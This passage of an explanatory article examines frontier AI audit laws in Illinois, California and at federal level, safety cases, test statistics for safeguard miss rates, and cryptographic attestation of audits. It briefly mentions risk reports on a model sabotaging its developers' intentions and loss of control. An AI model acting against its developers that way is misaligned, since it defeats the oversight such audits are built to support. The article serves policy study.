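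Finally, the lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a lead auditor who knowingly certifies a false result faces no penalty under the act, though laws on fraud or professional misconduct might apply. The act also doesn't specify whether the signature conveys limited or reasonable assurance, so two lead auditors could sign similar conclusions after very different amounts of work.

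Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The statute also requires the company to send "a copy of the redacted report" to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. They may ask for access, but again "with redactions", which can cover trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Summaries of the law are unclear on whether the state sees more than the public does. Cooley writes that the company provides the state with "the audit report" and doesn't mention redactions.

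The confusion may come from a separate clause that exempts any unredacted audit report the state has obtained, perhaps in an investigation, from public-records requests. That clause doesn't require the company to hand over a report. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have given the attorney general the unredacted report on request.

The company must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full report while the frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. But the company redacts the report after the auditor has signed, so no outsider routinely checks whether the redacted material is a trade secret or merely embarrassing.

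A company that skips the audit, publishes a deficient document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. The statute doesn't list refusing the auditor access as a violation, but an audit without the required access arguably doesn't meet the statute's audit requirement. A developer may eventually be able to comply with a federal law instead, if the state designates one with audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own.

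### California registers auditors without requiring audits

California legislators have tried repeatedly to require audits. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so would earlier versions of SB 53 and of bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care. The committee's staff conclude that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who may conduct audits and by what rules. In September 2026, the state enacted two laws that start to build that framework.

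California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. To register, an auditor supplies its credentials, its standard procedure and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. Registration does not test competence, and the registry must carry a notice that the state endorses nobody. Anyone can report misconduct, which can get an auditor removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general. Illinois's act has no comparable sanction for auditors.

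A registered auditor in California may not examine its own work, and may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company during the previous 12 months. Its report must describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. Illinois has a less clear rule for companies that refuse to provide either. The California auditor also signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements, whereas an Illinois lead auditor certifies the results.

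Registered auditors must keep the documentation behind their results for at least 10 years. That could be difficult for a firm that wants to use the same work for both states, because Illinois lets a company forbid its auditor from keeping materials.

SB 813 requires the same agency to develop criteria, by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. A designated organization may take payment from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. Under the statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no one has to hire one of these organizations or undergo a covered audit to develop or deploy AI in California.

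The legal reward for doing so is small. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an early version of the law, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a designated body had certified the system, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

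Dropping the presumption was probably wise while nobody knows how good these audits are, because a lax certificate could have defeated a legitimate claim. But dropping it also weakened the main incentive to volunteer for an audit. Cooley warns, in its discussion of Illinois, that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. A California company that suspects its safeguard is poor can avoid that risk by not commissioning an audit.

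### How the covered audit came to mean internal controls

Neither California law clearly instructs auditors to test a model, although earlier drafts came closer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a 2025 version that defined a covered audit as any audit "of an AI system or model" that a state statute required. In June 2026, SB 813 used "covered audit" to mean checking whether a system complied with state law, or assessing it against an "advanced safety standard" based partly on demonstrable outcomes. An auditor applying that standard would have had to judge whether the system's risk was acceptable for its intended purpose.

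Amendments in the Assembly committee that July introduced accounting language, redefining minimum compliance in terms of "operational effectiveness" and the "design and implementation of internal controls". By September, the advanced standard and the commission that was to write it had been removed. Both laws now define a covered AI audit as an examination of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for its AI and needs in order to comply with state law. Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's reporting and independence rules largely by following the rules of their own profession.

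The change has some advantages. Auditors already know how to examine internal controls, and the new definition covers voluntary audits, whereas the 2025 version would have applied only if another law required an audit. A developer could now hire a registered auditor to check whether it follows its SB 53 framework.

It's less clear whether the audit would cover the safeguard itself. A classifier that blocks harmful requests is arguably a "system" implemented for a model, and if the company's framework promises to use it, it may be necessary for compliance. On that reading, the auditor should find out whether the classifier works. On a narrower reading, the auditor checks only that someone tested it, that a manager approved the results, and that nobody can change the threshold without permission. A classifier could pass all three checks and still miss 1 harmful request in 50. The agency could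 settle the question through regulations under AB 1405.

### The White House Accord and the federal drafts

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, also relies on outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors will presumably examine, are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

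In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed verification organization every six months and give it timely access to unredacted materials, records and staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers, receive the audit results, refer suspected violations to the attorney general, and suspend or revoke the licenses of bad verifiers.

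The verifiers in the federal draft would check compliance and also assess whether the developer's framework, governance and risk mitigation were adequate. They would be expected to object to a weak commitment even if the developer had kept it, whereas an Illinois auditor can report that the commitment was kept without objecting to its weakness.

Anthropic published its own framework the same month. Independent evaluators would examine a developer's models, read its unredacted risk report, and publish a review stating whether they disagree with the company's estimate of each risk. They would also judge whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate, which is the check missing in Illinois. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company treated them.

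The June framework proposed only that the government explore licensing evaluators. A draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, required no license for them, according to The Next Web. Licensing would let the government exclude auditors who are incompetent or too deferential to developers before they do damage, and the threat of losing a license might keep the others careful. But a licensing office would have to decide what competence means in a field with very few experienced auditors, and a slow office could leave developers with almost nobody to hire. Auditing can start sooner without licenses, but developers then have more freedom to choose an undemanding evaluator.

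| | Who must have an audit | Checks on process | Checks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly | Yes | Only where the company's promises or statements call for it |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Yes | Possibly, if a safeguard counts as a "system" needed for compliance |
| Great American AI Act draft | Large frontier developers, every six months | Yes | Indirectly, by judging whether risk mitigation is adequate |
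| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Developers of advanced AI, regularly | Partly, through the risk report | Yes |

None of these schemes makes the auditor responsible for measuring how much harm a system has caused. The enacted laws also reverse the order used by Brundage and colleagues. At AAL-1, an auditor's conclusions mainly concern a system's properties, and AAL-2 adds the company's wider organization. An Illinois audit starts with the organization and may never examine the system. The auditor could read confidential files for months, interview senior managers and certify full compliance for a company whose safeguard misses 1 in 50 harmful requests, as long as the company never claimed a lower miss rate.

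## The case for requiring developers to prove safety before release

A company whose safeguard misses 1 in 50 harmful requests would pass its audit because no rule limits how many a safeguard may miss. A stricter regime would set a limit and require the developer to prove that its system met it before release. Meeting the limit would become a proof obligation, and any doubt about the evidence would keep the system off the market.

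Suppose a chatbot's safeguard may miss at most 1 in 1,000 cases, and the developer has run 1,000 random trials without a miss. A safeguard that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce that result 37% of the time, so the test shows neither that the safeguard meets the limit nor that it fails. The developer can release the chatbot today if the government has to prove danger before it can act, but needs about 2,000 more trials without a miss if the developer has to prove safety first.

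The main argument for requiring proof before release is that the developer can determine whether a system is safe more easily than anyone else, because it has the safeguard, the test requests and the staff. If the government has to prove that the system is unsafe, the developer may even be better off not looking for harmful requests that the safeguard misses. Penalties after the fact are also a poor remedy for the worst outcomes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cause more damage than the industry could pay for.

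But the rule would also delay good systems. A safeguard that misses 1 in 5,000 requests is five times better than the limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it has a 45% chance of at least one miss in 3,000 trials. To have a 95% chance of no misses, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 58,000. A longer test that tolerates a few misses is fairer to good safeguards, but it costs more to run. The rule also has to count every attempt, because a developer that can retake the test indefinitely will eventually pass with a bad safeguard.

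### Who wins when the evidence is unclear

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for binding tests of frontier models. He compares the models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wants regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model if it determined, in light of those tests, that the risks were unacceptable.

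According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it wasn't obvious what standards would be appropriate for such tests. Amodei explains the change by saying that the risks were unclear then and are "clearly here" now.

The aviation comparison suggests a stricter rule than the one Amodei proposed. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, but Amodei's wording would apparently let a company release a model while the government was still undecided. An outline Amodei published on November 30 is closer to the aviation rule. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further.

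Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, 2026, would require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, with independent verification organizations evaluating them. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models against standards set by the government before internal use as well as public release. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

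Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A regulator with only 1,000 clean trials as evidence could withhold approval under a licensing law like MONITOR, but could hardly show that a catastrophe was imminent.

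Members of Congress have proposed similar requirements. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have required the Department of Energy to test powerful models before they reached the market. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far only a framework, would require safety demonstrations for high-risk systems in isolated government facilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, the idea that California dropped from SB 1047.

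None of this is law. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 only encouraged companies to share models with the government a month before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will have a new opening when they take control of Congress next year, but reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

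Any of these schemes would depend on how quickly the evaluators work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework that requires the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate each model before release but doesn't let it block one, and that allows the developer to go ahead if the center misses a deadline. If the agency were understaffed, developers could release models before it had finished evaluating them. Under a rule requiring its approval, the same understaffing would delay every model, including the safe ones.

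The European Union asks developers for a safety argument but doesn't require its AI Office to approve that argument before release. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. A company that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office a "model report", generally by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company must justify its decision that the remaining risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

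### How aviation certifies software

Aviation authorities want a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli pointed out in 1993 that nobody can demonstrate such reliability by testing. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying for a single aircraft.

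Certification therefore relies heavily on how engineers specify, write and check the software. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that the main standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace requirements forward to code and tests, and code back to requirements. Code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works. The evidence must also pass review by someone who didn't produce it.

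A developer could trace part of its safeguard work by linking every rule in its harm policy to test requests, and every test request to a rule. If the policy prohibits help with nerve agents but no test request mentions them, the gap is then easy to find.

But the developer can't trace the nerve-agent rule into the classifier, because no line of code implements it. Training produces millions or billions of numbers that together make the classifier block most such requests. Zietsman quotes a description from a European aviation study of the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning as "statistical rather than deterministic". Aviation bodies are still drafting a separate standard for machine learning. So the comparison with airplanes is a good argument for placing the burden on the developer, but it doesn't show how the developer could meet it.

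Aviation's rules for changes are easier to apply to AI. Under DO-330, a companion standard for the tools that engineers use in certification, a changed tool needs requalification, and the applicant must work out which earlier evidence still holds. If only the tool's operating environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that loosened its blocking threshold on Tuesday couldn't cite Monday's 3,000 trials unless it showed that they still applied.

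Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation and outside validation have helped aviation innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability. But aviation's checks are less independent than the comparison suggests, because the FAA has long delegated part of the work to manufacturers' own employees, including Boeing's.

### A small safety case

If tracing isn't possible, the developer needs another way to connect its evidence to the conclusion that the system is safe. The nuclear, rail and offshore industries have long used safety cases for this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024) and described four arguments a developer might make: the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy despite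 being capable, or credible AI advisers vouch for it.

A safety case for the chatbot would start with the main claim that it is safe enough for public release behind version 4 of the safeguard. The argument might be that a user can get harmful help only if a request gets past the safeguard, that the safeguard stops nearly all harmful requests, and that the company closes an account after five blocked requests. Each part needs evidence. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, Moghaddam (2026) proposes a useful drafting rule: every claim must either link to at least one piece of evidence or be labelled an "assumption", and a person must approve each assumption.

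The table sorts the supporting claims into four kinds of assurance obligation. Tan devised them for AI-generated engineering work, but they suit a safeguard well.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Kind of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| No request reaches the model without passing through the safeguard | A machine-checked proof about the code that routes requests | Proved |
| The safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests | 3,000 random trials without a miss | Empirical |
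| Nobody may change the safeguard or its threshold without new trials | A recorded decision naming who can approve a change | Organizational |
| The test requests resemble what users send | A comparison with past traffic, and a review by specialists | Engineering |
| People whose accounts the company closes don't return under new names | None | Assumption |

Tan reserves the word "discharged" for obligations met by mathematical proof. The others can only be "satisfied with stated evidence". By that definition, the developer can discharge only the claim about routing, and even then it needs ordinary engineering evidence that its servers run the code covered by the proof.

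The assumption in the last row is the weakest part of the case. If the safeguard misses 1 in 1,000 independent requests, someone with one account gets five tries and has about a 0.5% chance of success, while someone with 200 accounts gets 1,000 tries and has a 63% chance. Moghaddam's rule would at least require the developer to write the assumption down. Software can enforce the rule, but it checks only that each claim has evidence attached, not whether the evidence is good.

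Even if every row held, someone would have to judge whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough. In a later paper by Clymer and other colleagues, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), testers acting as attackers measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer uses the result to model how far that effort would deter misuse. This is closer to what matters than a miss rate, but the model needs estimates of how many people would try and how soon they would give up, which are largely guesswork.

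A good safety case should also prevent a favorable number from counting as a pass when the evidence behind it is incomplete. In Tan's demonstration, an analysis of part of an aircraft wing, the calculated stresses looked acceptable, but the engineers lacked evidence that the calculation was accurate enough, which they had required in advance. They referred the question to engineering judgment instead of recording a pass. A developer with 3,000 clean trials and no record of how it chose the requests should do the same.

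Companies have started to publish arguments of this kind. Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report (2025) argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. The company published another report in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot appeared months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale, so it is an example of such an argument but not of a developer making one before release.

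### How many tests a claim needs

The 3/n formula behind the figure of 3,000 trials also shows how quickly the cost rises, since a claim ten times stricter needs ten times as many clean trials. (The 3 comes from the 95% confidence level: −ln 0.05 is about 2.996.)

| Claimed miss rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Time to check the requests at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
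| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | 50,000 hours |

A chatbot that receives 10 million harmful requests a month needs a miss rate of 1 in a million to limit misses to ten a month. Checking that the roughly 3 million test requests really are harmful would take one person 25 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A checker who makes one mistake in 1,000 would mislabel about 3,000 of them, far too many to support a claim of 1 miss in a million.

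AI graders could do the work much faster. But Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors among more than 350 language models, so three AI graders that agree may simply be making the same mistake.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the developer writes 100 harmful requests and has a program reword each one 30 times. If the safeguard treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the resulting 3,000 requests count as only 100 trials, and the upper limit is about 3 in 100. The safeguard would probably treat some rewordings differently, so the effective number of trials would be between 100 and 3,000, and the developer would have to estimate it.

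It also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the claim covers. If 1% of real harmful requests are in a language the testers left out, and the safeguard misses half of those, it misses at least 5 in 1,000 overall, which is five times the limit, and could still pass every test. Running three million more trials in the tested languages wouldn't reveal the problem.

The developer must also finish tuning the safeguard before drawing the test requests. If engineers adjust the threshold until the safeguard catches all 3,000, a clean result on those 3,000 is guaranteed and is no evidence that the safeguard will catch the next one. Tan notes that a statistical guarantee applies only to one version and one population of cases, so a new version or a new group of users requires new trials.

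### Could a developer prove safety mathematically?

A mathematical proof could avoid the sampling problem because it covers every possible input, including the ones an attacker would choose. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the most ambitious program of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, checkable by others, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of a prohibited outcome.

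For the chatbot, the world model would have to cover what people do with the chatbot's answers, and the specification would have to define harm. The verifier would then show that no request could raise the probability of harm above the limit.

The obvious objection to requiring proofs used to be the amount of work they took. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines, matched its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI has since greatly reduced the work needed for such proofs.

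A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for the proof about routing in the safety case. Developers could also prove that an AI agent can't spend more than a fixed sum, or that a server can't send files outside the company's network. These properties concern ordinary software around the model, and engineers can state them precisely. (Cryptographic proofs that a particular program ran are a separate matter, since they concern the computation and not its safety.)

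Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the claim that the safeguard blocks harmful requests, because people don't agree on what "harmful" means. By contrast, mathematicians agreed on the meaning of Fermat's Last Theorem, a one-line statement about whole numbers, for more than 350 years before anyone proved it. A student and someone planning an attack could ask about growing a particular bacterium in exactly the same words. A definition based on the text of the request can't distinguish them, so the specification would have to account for who is asking and what they intend to do.

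A developer could adopt a formal definition anyway and prove that the safeguard blocks everything that fits it. Tan distinguishes the approval of such a definition, which is a recorded decision, from its fidelity, which is how well it captures the original requirement. When the requirement is in ordinary language, a proof generally can't establish fidelity. If the definition omits 10 in every 1,000 requests that specialists would call harmful, the safeguard can let all 10 through even though the proof is flawless.

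To show that the definition omits fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, the developer would need a random sample of about 3,000 requests that specialists consider harmful, and all of them would have to fit the definition. The developer would then be relying on sampling again, with the same doubts about whether the sample resembles what users send.

Other fields have the same difficulty, even with less contested concepts. Fact-checking has a well-documented routine, but when Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking in *SoK*, they found no formal specification for putting a claim into checkable form or for correcting a published verdict.

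AI might also help with specifications, presumably by finding contradictions in a harm policy or types of request that the policy leaves out. People would still have to decide whether the policy should cover each of those types. Tan also warns about cases where a proof covers part of a requirement and reviewers look only at the remainder. If the two parts don't cover the whole requirement, nobody checks what is missing.

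### The Nimrod disaster

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, including the risk of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

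Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This could easily happen in the safeguard test. If the safeguard misses one request in 3,000, the developer needs about 4,740 trials in total to support its claim. If the team decides that the request wasn't really harmful, the miss no longer counts and the extra trials are unnecessary. The team might sincerely believe the request was harmless, especially if launch is a week away.

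Kierans and colleagues cite a similar finding about nuclear power in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Juraku and Sugawara found that the governance system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. A rule that makes release depend on a persuasive document could have the same effect on AI companies.

The usual remedy, having an independent reviewer try to break the argument, can also fail. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer who only reads the developer's document will probably miss the same problems the developer missed. To test the safeguard, a reviewer should write new harmful requests instead of rereading the old ones. Graders should decide whether each request is harmful before they learn whether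 the safeguard blocked it, so that they aren't tempted to relabel a missed request as harmless.

Anthropic's pilot report received a more serious challenge than the Nimrod's safety case did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review that agreed with the report's overall conclusion but criticized parts of its reasoning. The model was already on sale, so METR's objections couldn't delay its release. Under an approval rule, an unanswered objection could hold up a launch worth a lot of money. This would make reviewers much more powerful and give companies a strong reason to look for reviewers who rarely object.

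## The case for evidence that outsiders can check by computation

Companies have less reason to look for a lenient auditor if the audit depends less on the auditor's opinion. A computer can check some of what auditors now vouch for, such as whether a test log is intact or which version of a safeguard ran. Supporters of this approach want a customer or a journalist to be able to run the same check as the auditor, without the developer having to publish its model. People would still have to decide what to test and what the result means.

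Auditors also have secrets to protect, such as the harmful requests they use as tests. Sending these through the developer's ordinary interface reveals them to the developer, which may then train its next safeguard on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements don't adequately protect both sides' secrets, especially the evaluator's.

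### Hashes and digital signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. In practice, nobody can find a second file with the same hash or reconstruct the file from its hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of version 4 of its safeguard today and keep the file secret. If a court asks for the file in three years, anyone who sees it can recompute the hash and confirm that it is the same file.

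Hashes can also protect a log against later deletions. Suppose the developer hashes each entry together with the previous entry's hash and publishes the latest hash every evening. Deleting 19 failed tests a month later would change every hash from the first deletion onward, including those already published. But this protects only tests that were entered in the log.

A hash also hides only what is hard to guess. If a test had 3,000 requests and the developer published the hash of the line "misses: 2", anyone could hash all 3,001 possible lines and find the match. Adding a long random string to the line before hashing it prevents this.

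A digital signature connects a hash to the holder of a particular key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to sign the log's hash, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a different log. A developer that has signed its test log can't easily claim later that the auditor doctored it.

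But the developer can sign whatever it likes. If it leaves out the 19 failed tests and signs the shortened log, the signature will still be valid. Evidence about what happened on a machine has to be signed with a key that the developer doesn't control.

### How a chip attests to what it ran

Remote attestation uses a private key inside the processor. The chip derives this key from secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The chip also offers a trusted execution environment, or "enclave", and encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key so that the machine's owner can't normally read it.

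Trask and colleagues describe how a verifier finds out what is running in an enclave:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application.
2. The chip signs these hashes, along with a random number from the verifier, which shows that the report is new.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
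4. If they all match, the verifier encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.

To test the safeguard, the developer would load version 4 into the enclave and the auditor would load 3,000 harmful requests. The enclave would run the test and issue a signed report containing hashes of the safeguard and the requests, along with the number of misses. The developer couldn't change that number without invalidating the chip's signature.

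The third step is the difficult one, because the verifier has to know which hashes to expect. If the software is public and everyone who compiles it gets an identical file, the verifier can compute the right hash independently. The hashes also have to cover everything that matters. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure critical data and never to trust data they haven't measured. If an enclave hashes the safeguard but reads the blocking threshold from an unhashed settings file, the developer could set any threshold and the hashes would still match.

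Attestation also requires trust in the companies behind the hardware. Trask and colleagues say the remaining danger is collusion between the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer. In practice, users may have to trust the cloud provider alone. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat demonstration on Nvidia's H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) with an enclave. Its users still had to trust Microsoft's Azure, because Azure ran closed-source code underneath.

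### Attestable Audits on Llama 3.1

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step protocol for testing AI models this way. In the optional first step, an enclave compresses the model by storing its numbers less precisely, and attests that the compressed version came from the original. In the second step, the developer and the auditor send the encrypted model and test to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, with the hashes of the model and the test.

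In the third step, the model runs inside an enclave and answers the user's prompts. The enclave first checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the model, its test result, the prompt and the answer. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The hash check does this for one assumption, that the developer has not changed the model since the audit.

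Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper gives this overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost ratio between an ordinary processor without an enclave and the GPU. Most of the extra cost therefore came from not using a GPU, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the price.

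Even this slow prototype would be affordable for testing the safeguard. If 3,000 requests use 300,000 tokens, the test would cost about $17 and take 45 hours, compared with 36 cents and 25 minutes on the GPU. An auditor's fee would be far larger than either cost. GPU enclaves should remove most of the delay, since Trask and colleagues put the enclaves' computing overhead below 5%.

Compression is a more serious limitation. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original, although part of the loss came from answers that the software couldn't parse. The attestation shows only that the compressed model came from the original, and a difference that hardly matters on a knowledge test could matter a lot for a claim about 1 request in 1,000. A GPU enclave could run a model this small without compression, but Schnabl and colleagues expect that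 models too large for a single GPU will still need it.

The protocol also requires everyone to trust Amazon. Running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware would let people choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then expose both the model and the test.

### Auditing code that nobody outside may see

A verifier can't calculate the expected hash of a program it isn't allowed to see. If the developer supplies the hash, the verifier learns only that some program with that hash is running. *Attestable Audit*, a 2026 proposal whose title differs by one letter from the Cambridge paper's, solves this problem with two certificates.

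An enclave first compiles the secret source code and issues a build certificate, which links the source code's hash to the compiled program's hash. Another enclave runs audit tools on the same source code and issues an audit certificate, which links the source code's hash to the tools' settings and verdicts. Finally, the machine that runs the program attests to the program's hash in the usual way.

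The verifier checks that both certificates contain the same hashes of the source code and build settings, and that the program in the build certificate is the one now running. It may then conclude that the running program came from source code that received those verdicts. A developer that had clean code audited and ran something else would fail the check. The software in the two enclaves has to be public, or the verifier would have to take someone's word for what it does.

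The developer may have a machine-checked proof that no request reaches the chatbot without passing through the safeguard, but be unwilling to publish its code. An enclave could check the proof in private and certify the result, so the verifier would learn what the developer had proved without seeing the code or the proof.

A model does not need to be compiled, so an enclave would just run a benchmark on its weights (the numbers that training produces) and certify the score along with the weights' hash. An open-source server would then report the hash of the weights it had loaded.

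The verifier cannot conclude that the tools were good, or that no other audit failed. The certificates also don't cover libraries that the program loads from its environment at runtime, so someone could change those after the audit. If the manufacturer revokes a flawed version of the enclave's firmware, the developer has to run the audit again on a patched machine.

The proposal's prototype covered much less than the design. Running in an Intel enclave, it checked Python scripts for syntax errors and common security faults and issued audit certificates for them. It didn't include a build certificate or a running program to complete the chain.

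### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip. The developer could prove that the safeguard with a published fingerprint caught every request in a given set, without revealing anything else about the safeguard. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how these proofs work for neural networks.

The developer first commits to the safeguard's weights by publishing a fingerprint of them, which it can later use to prove facts about individual weights. It then expresses the network's calculations as equations. For functions that are hard to write as equations, it proves that each input-output pair appears in a table prepared in advance.

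Most of the calculations are matrix multiplications, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Suppose the developer claims that 2²⁰ terms, about a million, add up to v. A method called sumcheck treats the terms as values of a polynomial with 20 variables, each set to 0 or 1. The developer sends a polynomial g in the first variable, which should equal the sum over the other 19. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = v, picks a random number r, and asks the developer to show that the sum with the first variable set to r, which has half as many terms, equals g(r). After 20 rounds, the verifier has only one value left to check against the commitments.

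A developer that lied about v has to send a wrong polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks r at random from p possible numbers, the lie goes undetected in a round with probability at most d/p. With d = 2 and p around 2⁶¹, the chance that it goes undetected in any of the 20 rounds is less than 1 in 10¹⁶.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs in an audit. The auditor sets the scoring method and the pass mark. The auditor chooses the test only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't tune the safeguard to the auditor's requests. The developer does see the requests eventually, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version. An enclave could keep them secret.

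### Proofs about training

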